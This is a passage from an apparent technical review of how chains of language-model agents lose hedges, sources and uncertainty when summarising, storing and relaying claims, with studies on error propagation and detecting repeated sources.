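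These results concern scope more than hedges, since the models' broader claims often still contained words such as "may" and "suggests". The measure would probably miss the error in the battery chain, where the summariser deleted "may" from "The additive may slow capacity loss". That sentence was already in the present tense, so it would count as generalised both before and after the deletion. The measure does count a change from "was associated with" to "is associated with", although many readers would consider that ordinary summarising. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that a broad conclusion can be justified, but they used the original text as the standard because a user who asks for a summary has not asked for a new inference.

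All ten models date from March 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. We also can't assume that current systems overgeneralise less, since most of the newer models in the study overgeneralised more than the older ones. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that human raters may have rewarded confident, widely applicable answers during training, but they did not test this.

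Hirsch and colleagues found fairly few errors when agents condensed a single document. However, their judge checked only whether the document supported each sentence, and judges often accept claims slightly stronger than the source when that is the only test. The two studies' findings may therefore differ less than they seem to.

### Storing: which memories lose their hearsay

Unlike a summary, which usually reaches its reader with other material from the same task, a memory may reach an agent months later, when nobody remembers the conversation behind it. Kwon, who coined "factwashing", checked two sets of stored memories for lost sources or hedges.

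One set came from the public archive of emails from Enron, a collapsed American energy company. A model with an ordinary memory-writing prompt extracted 1,415 candidate memories from email threads. Kwon labelled 101 of them without knowing which an automatic detector had flagged, and judged that 29 would mislead a later reader. Only two of the 29, or 7%, were misleading because they had lost a hedge, an attribution, a negation or a limit on scope. The other 27 contained invented or wrongly inferred claims. One was "Lynn works with Steve in logistics", but the sender had only asked Lynn and Steve whether the logistics department could build a report.

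The other set came from conversations written to contain hearsay. In that set, 11 of 20 misleading memories (55%) had lost the claim's standing. Both percentages are shares of the misleading memories, although Kwon's later paper on labelled fields describes them as shares of all memory writes.

The difference between the sets is unlikely to be an accident of sampling (p = 0.0005), but its exact size is unreliable because Kwon was the only labeller and used different procedures for the sets. When Kwon labelled 40 of the email memories a second time, only 28 got the same label. The results still suggest that the main risk depends on the material. A developer whose agent reads business email may need to look for invented facts first, while one whose agent listens to office conversation should worry more about rumours.

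Kwon also ran mem0, a widely used memory system, on ten pieces of hedged hearsay. It stored eight memories, and the detector flagged five of them. The detector also wrongly flagged one of five memories from confident sources, so a flag is not proof of a loss. From "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg", mem0 recorded that Alice had become an administrator around late July or early August 2026, dropping the hedge and adding a date that the input did not give. These results come from a single run, and in another run mem0 stored nothing from the same kind of input.

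### Why a second model may miss the loss

The detector, also called FACTWASH, compares each memory with its source using lists of words. This works well for negation, because English has few ways to say "not". On text that Kwon had not used to build the lists, the detector found 94% of the negations that other researchers had marked, but only 66% of the hedges and 49% of the attributions. People signal doubt in many more ways, including "my sense is" and "scuttlebutt". When Kwon added forty terms to catch a set of unusual phrasings, the share detected rose from 25% to 92%, but the detector caught only 14% of a new set written afterwards.

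A language model should cope better with unfamiliar phrasing, and it did on deliberately difficult examples. But when models compared each real memory with its source, they missed at least half of the misleading ones.

| Checker | Misleading memories caught, 44 real memories | Misleading memories caught, 46 difficult examples |
|---|---|---|
| Word lists | 95% | 58% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 92% |
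| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50% | Not tested |

The models' explanations suggest that they checked whether the main point survived, and so approved the deletions a summariser makes to keep it. When Claude Haiku 4.5 approved a misleading memory, it gave reasons such as "the memory accurately captures the core fact". About a quarter of the word lists' flags on these memories were false alarms, as were about two thirds of their flags on the email set.

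Kwon asked the two models only whether the memory would mislead someone who read it later. Asking about hedges and sources might have caught more, as asking about strength did in ForceBench.

To check a memory, a checker also needs the right part of the source. A record might link the memory to a single message, such as "yes, use that one", which makes no sense without the messages before it. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) examined memories whose cited messages did not support them and found support for nearly 60% elsewhere in the earlier history. A checker that reads only the cited message would reject many sound memories. Even with more context, models still disagreed about which unsupported memories to reject, and more detailed checks sometimes rejected valid ones.

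In the same experiments, distorted or missing memories could substantially change an agent's later answers. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon found that agents responded to how confidently a memory was phrased and paid little attention to its source.

### Keeping several hypotheses in memory

Storage can erase doubt about why something failed, as well as the fact that a claim was hearsay. Suppose an online service called API X fails to respond several times. An agent might store "API X failed" and stop using it, so it would never find out whether the service had only been limiting how often the agent could call it.

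In *Belief Memory*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose storing both explanations, "permanently down" and "temporarily limited", each with its own probability. When the agent looks up API X, it sees both and may try the service again.

A model reads each new observation and estimates how strongly it supports a conclusion, as a number Δ from 0 to 1. If the conclusion is already in memory with probability p, the new value is

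p′ = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ),

with a maximum of 0.99. This formula, known as noisy-OR, treats each observation as a separate chance to establish the conclusion. A new conclusion starts between 0.7 and 0.9, even if the model's estimate is lower. If an observation supports a rival conclusion, the old one drops to 0.25, and the memory keeps its previous value as history.

The battery claim shows how these rules work. The strengths in this table are hypothetical.

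| Observation | Strength (Δ) | "Slows capacity loss" | "No effect" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot study says "may slow" | 0.4 | 0.70 | |
| A second small trial agrees | 0.5 | 0.85 | |
| A third trial agrees | 0.6 | 0.94 | |
| A forum post reports no effect | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

The memory preserves the disagreement, which a single stored conclusion would lose. But the numbers can mislead in both directions. The pilot study's weak evidence enters at 0.70, which strengthens the claim without new evidence. One forum post then outweighs three trials. The formula also assumes that each observation is independent, so repeating a rumour raises its probability. Liao and colleagues state that the stored values are confidence scores for ranking and updating, not calibrated probabilities, but an agent that sees "0.70" beside a conclusion may not know that.

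Despite these crude rules, the system did well on two benchmarks. LoCoMo tests question answering about long conversations that span many sessions, and its F1 score measures how closely the words of an answer match the correct one. ALFWorld, the simulated household, measures the share of tasks completed.

| Memory system | LoCoMo, GPT-4o-mini (F1) | LoCoMo, GPT-4o (F1) | ALFWorld, Qwen3-Next-80B |
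|---|---|---|---|
| Belief Memory | 42.4 | 42.9 | 59.9% |
| Mem0 | 35.2 | 39.7 | 39.8% |
| ReadAgent | 9.2 | 10.0 | 54.0% |

The ALFWorld figure for Belief Memory comes from a version that used half of the available records. With all the records, Belief Memory completed 58.7% of tasks, while an agent without memory completed about 22%. Belief Memory's lead on LoCoMo is smaller when compared with the score of 41.0 that Mem0's own developers reported for GPT-4o-mini.

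It is less clear how much of the gain comes from keeping alternatives. When Liao and colleagues replaced the probabilities with single conclusions, the LoCoMo score fell to 22.6 and ALFWorld success to 28.7%. But Mem0 also stores single conclusions and did much better, so the stripped-down version was probably a weak example of a system that stores them.

In a more direct test of the original problem, the researchers planted false conclusions in the ALFWorld memory and then supplied a mixture of accurate and noisy observations. Belief Memory corrected the false entries nearly twice as often as a memory with single conclusions, and took 4.75 steps on average. In a separate LoCoMo analysis, the true conclusion ended up with the highest score in 87.7% of cases. These tests show that ranking conclusions was useful, but not that the memory preserves a source's own hedge.

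### Relaying: whose uncertainty does a measurement capture?

An orchestrator often repeats what a subagent found. *Lost in Communication*, a study presented at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, tested whether measuring the orchestrator's confidence in its final answer also reveals the subagent's doubts. In the study, an orchestrator relayed a single subagent's reply, and the researchers measured both agents' uncertainty with four standard methods. They used three open models on tasks that involved recalling facts, estimating quantities and using tools.

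The two agents' uncertainty correlated only weakly, even when the relayed content was fixed. The study calls this "vanishing uncertainty". It may happen because the orchestrator only has to repeat what the subagent reports. If a subagent is uncertain whether the count is 24 or 42 and reports "24 cells", the orchestrator can assign those tokens a high probability and produce them in every sample. Its measured confidence then reflects how sure it is about what to write, not whether the subagent counted correctly.

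This finding concerns the loss of measured uncertainty, which can happen even when the hedge survives in the text. An orchestrator could faithfully write "the subagent was unsure whether there were 24 or 42 cells" and still assign high probability to every token. A reader would see the doubt, but an automatic alarm based on token probabilities would not go off. To catch such cases, the software has to measure the uncertainty at the subagent and send the result with its reply.

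The supporting evidence may be even more useful to the orchestrator than a statement of doubt. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) has subagents send reports with three parts: the state of the work, including any uncertainty; a request for a change of plan; and evidence from the tools. In an experiment on GAIA2, a benchmark for agents, removing any one part lowered the success rate. The rate fell most without the evidence, which the orchestrator needed to judge whether the report was reliable. Each result averages only two runs, and the state section contains more than uncertainty, so the experiment doesn't cleanly compare evidence with hedges.

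### When the number survives but its meaning changes

Even if an agent passes a confidence number along exactly, the next agent may attach it to the wrong thing. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, describe a statement of uncertainty as a signal together with the context needed to interpret it:

u = ⟨s, o, d, r, (a, c)⟩

Here s is the signal, o is what it is about, d is the decision it serves, r is the place where it becomes available, a is whose uncertainty it expresses, and c is who uses it. In the battery chain, the signal could stay at 0.95 while everything else changes:

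| Part | In the reading agent's note | In the final report |
|---|---|---|
| Signal (s) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Object (o) | Whether the agent read "24 cells" correctly | Whether the additive works |
| Decision (d) | Whether to reread the study | Whether to use the additive |
| Place (r) | The software's working notes | A document for people |
| Whose uncertainty (a) | The reading agent's | The researchers' |
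| User (c) | The reading agent | The engineer |

Some of these changes are normal, since a note has to leave the software for an engineer to read it. The damage comes from the change of object, which the taxonomy calls "object drift", and from using a number for a weightier decision than it can support, which it calls "role mismatch". For example, a score may be good enough for deciding which notes to reread but far too weak for deciding what to put in a battery.

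The loss is particularly easy to overlook when a claim comes from a structured record. Suppose a graph gives a confidence of 0.95 to the link "study – tested – 24 cells" and 0.40 to "additive – slows – capacity loss". The next agent accepts only text, so a converter writes "A study tested 24 cells and found that the additive slows capacity loss (confidence: 0.95, 0.40)". Both numbers remain, but a reader has to guess which claim each one qualifies. If a later agent keeps only the higher number, the weaker claim appears to have 95% confidence. Xia and colleagues call this separation of numbers from their claims "structural flattening".

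A test that only compares the numbers before and after a hand-off would miss all of these errors. The taxonomy classifies mechanisms from existing research but does not measure how often they occur, so developers can't use it to decide which to fix first. It recommends that the interface between agents include what each signal is about and how it is meant to be used.

Xia and colleagues also identify a trade-off that applies to Shi and colleagues' proposal. Almost any two programs can exchange a single number, but it carries little information about its scope. A probability range, a set of alternatives or a model's internal state can preserve more information, but fewer programs can accept it. If the receiving program can't accept the richer signal, the developer must convert it to something simpler, and the extra detail is lost at the hand-off.

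## Do errors grow as the chain gets longer?

At each hand-off, an agent can introduce an error or correct an earlier one. Errors accumulate along the chain if agents add them faster than they remove them.

### If no agent ever corrects a mistake

Suppose each agent has a 5% chance of making an error in a claim, independently of the other agents, and passes on every earlier error. The claim is correct after n stages only if all n agents got it right, which has a probability of 0.95ⁿ. The risk of an error is therefore

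1 − 0.95ⁿ.

This gives 5% after one stage, 18.5% after four and 40% after ten. In a report with 20 claims that each went through four such agents, we would expect three or four claims to contain an error. Halving each agent's error rate to 2.5% would not offset lengthening the chain from four agents to ten, because the combined risk would still rise from 18.5% to 22%.

The formula gives a misspelt name and a missing "may" the same weight. It also uses the same error rate for every stage, although a program that copies a field is far more reliable than a model that rewrites a paragraph. Its most pessimistic assumption is that no agent removes an error.

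### Letting agents reject errors

*PropUQ-MAS* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. It estimates the risk that each output in a chain is wrong, using a graph with one node per output. Output p is a "parent" of output v if the agent that wrote v could see p when writing it. An agent that produces two outputs gets two nodes, so the graph has no loops.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
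| r_v | The probability that output v is wrong |
| u_v | The probability that the agent writing v makes an error of its own |
| Pa(v) | The set of v's parents |
| α_pv | The probability that the agent writing v accepts what p says, given that p is wrong |

An output is wrong if its agent makes an error of its own or accepts an error from a parent. Parent p is wrong with probability r_p, and the agent then accepts the error with probability α_pv, so p passes on an error with probability α_pv r_p. The output is correct only if the agent makes no error and no parent passes one on. If all these events are independent, their probabilities multiply, which gives

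r_v = 1 − (1 − u_v) ∏ (1 − α_pv r_p),

where the product ∏ runs over the parents in Pa(v). For an agent with no parents, the product is 1 and the risk is just u_v.

In a line, each agent after the first has one parent. If u is 0.05 and α is 0.8, the second agent's risk is 1 − 0.95 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.05) = 8.8%. The third agent's risk is 11.7% and the fourth's is 13.9%. The table compares this with agents that accept every error and agents that accept 30% of them.

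| Errors accepted (α) | 1 agent | 2 agents | 4 agents | 10 agents | Very long chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5.0% | 9.8% | 18.5% | 40.1% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 5.0% | 8.8% | 13.9% | 19.5% | 20.8% |
| 0.3 | 5.0% | 6.4% | 6.9% | 7.0% | 7.0% |

With α = 1, the formula reduces to 1 − 0.95ⁿ. For any lower α, the risk levels off at u / (1 − α(1 − u)), because agents reject more errors when more reach them.

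The risk can also fall. Suppose the reading agent in the battery chain worked from a bad scan and has a 50% chance of being wrong. If the next agent makes its own errors 5% of the time but accepts only 20% of its parent's errors, its risk is 1 − 0.95 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.5) = 14.5%. If it accepted 80% of them (α = 0.8), the risk would still fall to 43%, because 50% is far above the level where such a chain settles.

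The formula assumes that rejecting an error repairs it. But an agent might doubt a misread "42 cells" and replace it with another wrong number. Such failed corrections fit the formula only as new errors by the agent, so an estimate of u has to include them.

### A critic that introduces the error

Liu and colleagues give an example in which the critic, the agent meant to catch mistakes, makes a mistake itself. The agents are told that one-third of 36 penguins swim away and another one-third go into a cave, and they have to say how many remain. The expected answer is 12, but the critic suggests that the second one-third might refer to the 24 penguins left after the first group swims away, which would give 16.

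| Agent | Result of its reasoning | Its own uncertainty | Acceptance of the previous agent | Risk from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 12 | 0.15 | | 0.15 |
| Critic | 16 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.773 |
| Refiner | 16 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.787 |
| Solver | 16 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.738 |

The solver followed the refined plan correctly and reported an uncertainty of only 0.10. A program that checked only that number would accept the answer. The formula gives 0.738 because it includes the critic's uncertainty.

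The formula handles agreement between outputs less well. If α is 0.8 and an agent with u = 0.05 reads three outputs that each have a 5% risk, its risk is 16.0%, compared with 8.8% if it reads only one of them. That makes sense if the agent combines three different facts, since any of them could be wrong. But if the three outputs independently give the same answer to the same question, their agreement should usually make the answer more credible. The formula can't reflect this, because each extra parent can only raise the risk, whether or not it agrees with the others.

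### How well does the formula find wrong answers?

To use the formula, a program needs values for u and α. Liu and colleagues took u from token probabilities or from the model's stated uncertainty. For α, they asked each agent, after it had written its output, to rate from 0 to 1 how much it had relied on each parent. In the formula, though, α is slightly different. It is the chance of accepting a parent's output when that output is wrong, and the agent usually doesn't know whether the output is wrong.

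The ratings still predicted when agents would repeat a parent's error. When a parent was wrong, agents repeated the error 5.0% of the time in the group with the lowest ratings and 97.3% in the group with the highest. But the ratings added little to the results. In a test with the model Qwen3-8B, replacing every rating with 1 lowered AUROC, which measures how well scores rank wrong answers above right ones, by only 0.003 to 0.044. In eight of the nine comparisons, most of the improvement came from including the parents' uncertainty.

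The full test used four open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, in groups of four agents. Each group worked in a line, in a hierarchy where one agent summarised the other three, or in a mesh where all four could read one another's messages. Besides AUROC, Liu and colleagues report the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much accuracy improves when a program discards the highest-risk answers. A value of 0 is no better than discarding answers at random, and 1 means the program discards the wrong answers first. The table compares the final agent's own uncertainty with the risk from the formula in five settings, chosen to show the range of results.

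| Model, task and arrangement | Source of u | AUROC | Rejection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, medical exam questions, mesh | Stated | 0.718 → 0.854 | 0.429 → 0.626 |
| Qwen3-8B, medical exam questions, line | Stated | 0.600 → 0.791 | 0.217 → 0.482 |
| Gemma-3-12B, programming, line | Stated | 0.684 → 0.742 | 0.277 → 0.465 |
| Qwen3-4B, school maths, line | Stated | 0.466 → 0.501 | −0.073 → −0.068 |
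| Gemma-3-12B, school maths, hierarchy | Token probabilities | 0.535 → 0.498 | 0.063 → 0.060 |

Across the main tests, the median gain for final answers was 7.3% in AUROC and 41% in the rejection ratio. The 41% gain is large partly because many starting values were close to zero. In some settings the formula made a weak signal useful, but in others the result was still about as good as guessing.

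Both measures depend only on the ranking of answers, so these tests do not show whether about 14% of the answers assigned a 13.9% risk are wrong.

The formula's two independence assumptions are another reason for caution. It assumes that an agent's own errors are independent of the errors it receives, but a misleading note can also make an agent reason badly. It also assumes that parents pass on errors independently of one another, which fails if they all rely on the same faulty source. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that both assumptions can fail, but justify them because the calculation is fast and needs only one run of the chain.

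### Uncertainty inherited from earlier decisions

An agent can also inherit uncertainty from its own earlier steps. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, split the uncertainty about a decision into an intrinsic part and an extrinsic, or inherited, part. Let x be the task and yₜ the decision at step t. In terms of entropy H,

H(yₜ | x) = H(yₜ | earlier decisions, x) + I(yₜ ; earlier decisions | x).

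The intrinsic part, H(yₜ | earlier decisions, x), is the uncertainty about the current decision that remains once the earlier ones are fixed. The inherited part, the mutual information I, is how much knowing the earlier decisions would reduce the uncertainty about the current one.

Suppose an agent is equally likely to choose either of two search queries about the battery additive. One query always leads to the answer "slows capacity loss", and the other always leads to "no effect". The intrinsic uncertainty of the last step is 0, because repeating it with the same query always gives the same answer. The inherited uncertainty is ln 2, or about 0.69, because the answer depends entirely on an even choice between the two queries.

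Calculating the inherited uncertainty exactly would require following every possible sequence of decisions, so UProp samples some complete runs and several alternative decisions at each step. It then estimates the inherited uncertainty from how much the alternatives differ from the decision taken. Its AUROC was 2.3% to 11% higher than that of methods designed for single steps on tasks that involved operating a computer or answering questions from several documents.

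UProp was slower and less accurate than PropUQ-MAS when Liu and colleagues, who developed PropUQ-MAS, compared the two on medical questions. UProp took 11.3 seconds per question and had an AUROC of 0.650, while PropUQ-MAS with token probabilities took 1.3 seconds and had an AUROC of 0.842. Liu and colleagues had to write their own version of UProp because no official code was available. Duan and colleagues had also designed UProp for one agent's successive steps rather than a group of agents.

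Neither method tells us whether real chains accumulate errors. For that, researchers need to know which claims are wrong at each stage.

### Three agents, fewer unsupported claims

In one such experiment, measured errors fell along the chain. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three on ten topics, including photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. Every agent received the original prompt and all earlier answers, then wrote a new answer.

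A program split each answer into single claims and gave the answer a hallucination score between 0 and 1. The score combined how closely each claim matched a list of verified facts with a language model's estimate of how likely the claim was to be unsupported. A separate measure of factual accuracy showed how well the claims agreed with the verified facts.

| Chain | Hallucination score, first → last agent | Factual accuracy, first → last agent |
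|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 0.413 → 0.345 | 0.795 → 0.790 |
| Three agents | 0.422 → 0.272 | 0.789 → 0.769 |

The hallucination score fell by about a third in the longer chains, but accuracy also fell slightly. Both can fall together because the score depends on more than the share of false claims. A true claim can raise it if the list of verified facts contains nothing similar, and an agent can lower it by deleting claims. When Jamshidi and colleagues followed individual claims from one agent to the next, they classed 35% as corrected and 19% as weakened, while 21% remained as unsupported as before, 7% got worse and 11% disappeared. In about 4% of cases, an agent damaged or removed a correct claim.

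The effect of an agent's position is also hard to separate from the effect of its model. The reported averages imply that GPT-5.3 always wrote first in the main experiment, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. The last agent's low score could therefore reflect LLaMA's writing style as well as its chance to revise earlier answers. Another experiment with three-agent chains varied the order.

| Last model | Final hallucination score in two orders | Final factual accuracy |
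|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-70B | 0.263 and 0.271 | 0.772 and 0.769 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.286 and 0.304 | 0.776 and 0.781 |
| GPT-5.3 | 0.326 and 0.338 | 0.789 and 0.791 |

The choice of last model clearly mattered, and the models with lower hallucination scores also had lower accuracy. But GPT-5.3's hallucination score was about 0.42 when it wrote first and about 0.33 when it wrote last, so revising earlier answers seems to have helped.

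However, a model that answered from retrieved documents was more accurate than the three-agent chain, with an accuracy of 0.815, although its hallucination score was also higher, at 0.352. This is consistent with the chain removing doubtful material without adding much new evidence.

### Planted errors that become harder to find

An error can also stay in a chain and become harder to recognise. In *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), Singh and Pawar built a chain of four agents that answered questions about companies' financial filings. A researcher extracted figures, an analyst worked with them, a writer drafted the text and a reviewer edited it. All four used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The questions came from FinanceBench, a set of 150 with answers that experts had taken from real filings.

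Software planted 346 errors in the researcher agent's output before any other agent read it. At each of the four stages, GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without access to the right answers. Its detection rate fell from 72.0% at the first stage to 50.9% at the last, and 23.7% of the planted errors survived in the final output without being detected at all.

For example, a filing might list revenue of $71.2 billion, up from $70.0 billion a year earlier, but the researcher might write $81.2 billion in the note.

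| Stage | Text | What a checker needs to find the error |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | "Revenue was $81.2 billion." | The figure in the filing |
| Analyst | "Revenue grew by 16%." | Both years' figures and a calculation |
| Writer | "The company grew strongly." | Both figures, a calculation and a view of what "strongly" means |
| Reviewer | Approves the writer's sentence | The same, and a reason to doubt an approved text |

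True growth was under 2%, so the writer's sentence is badly wrong, but it contains no number to look up. Singh and Pawar describe this as moving through four states, from raw fact to derived figure, to narrative, and finally to "invisible". They report that 24.6% of errors escape detection at the first hand-off, 48.3% at the second and 89.3% at the third. These can't be the pass rates of three successive filters, because multiplying them gives 10.6%, not the 23.7% above. They are more useful as a sign that checking gets harder at each step.

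The detection rate can fall without the number of errors growing. All the errors entered at the same point, and the agents could have removed some of them, leaving the judge nothing to find in those cases. A stronger judge, Qwen3.5-397B, caught 87.0% of errors at the first stage. Singh and Pawar project from their model that it would catch only 60–65% at the last.

They also tested where to put a check that looks up evidence. When it ran only at the end of the chain, 58.4% of errors survived, only 2.3 percentage points fewer than with no check. When the same tools checked the text at each hand-off, 16.2% survived. The 23.7% comes from a different experiment, so it can't be compared with these survival rates.

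Singh and Pawar conclude that when a system verifies matters more than whether it verifies. Their comparison supports checking at hand-offs, but it changes the number of checks as well as their timing, and both matter. In the earlier example, four agents each have a 5% chance of adding an error and accept every earlier one. A single check at the end that catches 75% of errors would reduce the risk of a final error from 18.5% to 4.6%. The same check after every agent would reduce it to 1.6%, even if errors never became harder to find, because several checks could catch an early error. This assumes that each check has a 75% chance of catching an error that earlier checks missed. If the check always misses the same errors, repeating it leaves the risk at 4.6%.

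Researchers could separate the two effects by running one check per chain and varying only its position. If a developer can run only one check, Singh and Pawar recommend placing it at the hand-off between the researcher and the analyst, where 75.4% of errors are still catchable. A check there would not catch errors that the analyst or writer introduces later.

Errors may not be visible in the pattern of steps in a log. *Trace Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi Agent Systems* (2026) describes runs that keep a similar structure even though contaminated information makes their output wrong. In other runs, the agents take a detour and recover. Common verification measures did not catch the contamination.

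### Telephone games

In the children's game of telephone, players whisper a message from one to the next and compare the last version with the original. Researchers have run versions of the game with language models, usually for many more rounds than a chain of agents would need.

*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) had models translate short English documents into another language and back, up to 100 times. One was a news story about a lorry driver whose load of slabs wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After 10 rounds through Thai, the text described a bus that received a $50,000 fine. By round 100, it described a small car that received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a large rock and an explosion.

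The researchers measured the share of facts in each version that agreed with the original. With Llama-3.1-8B and the news articles, this share fell more than four times as steeply when the text was translated through Thai as through French. When chains mixed several languages and models, at most 7.5% of the facts still agreed with the original after ten rounds. Distortion also built up when the models only rephrased English text, so translation was not the only cause.

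One test by Mohamed and colleagues suggests that the degradation is not inevitable, although they describe it that way. With the temperature near zero and French as the intermediate language, factuality dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed stable. At that temperature, a model nearly always gives the same output for the same input, so a text that comes back unchanged once will keep coming back unchanged. Higher temperatures made the loss worse, and stricter instructions not to add, omit or change details reduced it. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the speed of the decline is a poor guide to current systems.

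Repeated rewriting can also push texts in a consistent direction. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) had models rewrite each of 20 human-written texts 50 times, with each agent receiving only the previous version. They tracked the texts' toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. They say a chain has an "attractor" if texts that start out very different end up similar. Attractors were stronger when the models had more freedom, such as when they continued a story rather than rephrased it. The study did not measure truth or hedging, but a model that slightly prefers plain assertions could similarly push hedged claims toward certainty, even if the change in a single rewrite is too small to notice.

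Instructions also affect how accurately agents pass on a message. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of simulations that use language models to study social behaviour, repeated an earlier telephone game with 15 agents. The original prompt told agents to pass on the message "as accurately as possible". Without that phrase, the messages lost their similarity to the original significantly faster. Agents given this shorter prompt did not differ significantly from agents told to be as inaccurate as possible (p = 0.079), but this p-value is close to the usual threshold of 0.05, so the two groups may still have behaved differently.

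An instruction to be accurate spoils a simulation of gossip, but it is a simple safeguard for a developer to add. Peters and Chin-Yee found that a similar request made summaries of research more general, but their models had to choose what to cut from a text, while these agents only had to relay a message. The audit also used a different measure, comparing the overall meaning of two messages, so a sentence that lost only the word "may" would probably still score as very similar.

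### Why the results differ

The experiments gave later agents different material to work with and measured different things.

| Study | What later agents received | What the researchers measured | Result along the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamshidi and colleagues | The original prompt and all earlier answers | Unsupported claims and factual accuracy | Fewer unsupported claims, slightly lower accuracy |
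| Singh and Pawar | Work based on a note with a planted error | Whether a judge could find the error | Detection fell |
| Mohamed and colleagues | The latest translation or rewording | Agreement with the original facts | Agreement fell, but stabilised at very low temperature |
| *The PIMMUR Principles* | The previous agent's message | Similarity to the original message | Similarity fell faster without an instruction to be accurate |

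In Liu and colleagues' terms, these conditions affect α, the chance that an agent accepts an error. An agent in a telephone game cannot tell that a bus was once a lorry, because the sentence about the bus makes sense and the original is gone. It will accept nearly every plausible error. The agents in Jamshidi and colleagues' chains, however, could go back to the question and compare several answers.

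But the original prompt alone can't explain their success, because it contained a question rather than evidence. The topics probably helped. A model can correct a mistake about photosynthesis from memory because the subject appears often in its training data. It can't do that for one company's revenue or the number of cells in an obscure pilot study. An agent has to look up facts like these in the source, and Singh and Pawar's checks at each hand-off made a large difference because they used the source.

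The explanation fits these results but remains untested, because none of the experiments varied access to the source while keeping the model, task and instructions the same. If it is right, the length of a chain matters less than what each agent can consult. In the battery chain, as in Cao and Dou's chain of five summaries, each agent receives only the previous agent's text. If the report writer also received the sentence from the pilot study, it could compare the two versions and restore the "may", however many agents had handled the claim.

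## How can a chain tell independent sources from one source repeated?

Suppose three subagents each report that the battery additive slows capacity loss. Before reading the reports, the orchestrator gives the claim a 20% probability of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. A study reporting the effect is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false, so each independent study multiplies the odds by four.

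| Reports read | Three independent studies | One study reported three times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 4 (20%) | 1 to 4 (20%) |
| One | 1 to 1 (50%) | 1 to 1 (50%) |
| Two | 4 to 1 (80%) | 1 to 1 (50%) |
| Three | 16 to 1 (94%) | 1 to 1 (50%) |

The orchestrator may receive the same three sentences whether its subagents read three different studies or all read the same one. If it simply counts the sentences, it will output a probability of 94% when its evidence may justify only 50%. To tell the two cases apart, it needs the lineage of each report, which shows the study it came from.

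A second agent that reads the pilot study can catch a mistake in the first agent's reading, but it can't add to the 24 cells. Many cases fall between the two columns. For example, two trials that used the same faulty instrument usually provide more evidence than one trial but less than two independent ones.

### Copied databases and cited papers

Database researchers studied this problem long before chains of AI agents existed. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) gives an example in which five sources list where five researchers work, and two of the sources copied from a third, with some errors. Two sources correctly list Dewitt at Microsoft Research, but three list the University of Wisconsin, so the copied error wins a majority vote. Majority voting gets three of the five researchers wrong.

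Their method can detect copying even if no source discloses it, because shared errors are stronger evidence of copying than shared correct answers. Two careful sources often agree on the right answer but rarely pick the same wrong one by chance. The table assumes that a source makes an error with probability ε = 0.2, that there are n = 10 possible wrong values, and that a copier copies a given value with probability c = 0.8.

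| What two sources give | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies the other | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same true value | (1 − ε)² = 0.64 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| The same false value | ε²/n = 0.004 | 0.16 | 40 |
| Different values | 0.356 | 0.07 | 0.2 |

With these numbers, one shared error multiplies the odds of copying by 40, while one shared truth multiplies them by only 1.2. The method then counts a source that copies from one other source as 1 − c, or 0.2, of a vote, because it may have provided the value independently. Wisconsin's three votes shrink to 1.4, so Microsoft Research wins with 2.

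Finding the copiers and working out which values are false each depend on the other, so Dong and colleagues refine the two estimates in turn. This method works best when sources overlap on many items. Three web pages that share only one sentence about a battery additive provide very little evidence for either estimate.

Citations in scientific papers can make a claim look better supported than it is. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced a belief about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, through 242 papers and 675 citations. The belief was that patients' muscle produces a protein called beta amyloid and that this protein injures the muscle. Authors tended to cite papers that supported the belief and neglect those that weakened it. Papers with no data of their own repeated it, and some citations presented a hypothesis as fact. Greenberg found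 the same patterns in successful grant applications.

According to The Scholarly Kitchen (2009), a blog on academic publishing, the network's most authoritative papers included four from one laboratory. Two of the four used the same data but did not cite each other. A program that only followed citations would have treated them as independent. It would also have had to compare authors, methods or data to find the connection.

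### Do models notice that pages share an origin?

LaunderBench, the benchmark with the fictional town of Veramoor, tests whether language models discount repeated claims. Jiao and colleagues created 100 scenarios about invented people, places and things. In each, a model receives five web pages in random order. Each page shows its domain and which of the other pages it cites. All five give the same value (a founding date, for example), but every citation path leads to one weak origin, such as a forum guess, an unsourced wiki edit or satire that others took seriously.

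The pages may cite one another in a line, all cite the origin directly, or form two chains that look separate but meet at the origin. Ninety-six scenarios also have a matched control in which at least two independent primary records support the claim, so a model that labels every claim doubtful would do badly on them.

Twelve models were prompted to answer a question and state how well established the answer was. A judge model then decided whether each answer presented the value as established fact. Five human annotators checked a sample, and their majority verdict on this distinction matched the judge's every time.

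In a separate test, Jiao and colleagues isolated the effect of the citation links. They wrote 100 pairs of page sets in a uniform, neutral style. The sets in each pair differed only in two links, which determined whether the pages traced back to one origin or two. The table shows, for both tests, how often each model called the claim established.

| Model | Main test: one weak origin | Main test: independent records | Links only: one origin | Links only: two origins |
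|---|---|---|---|---|
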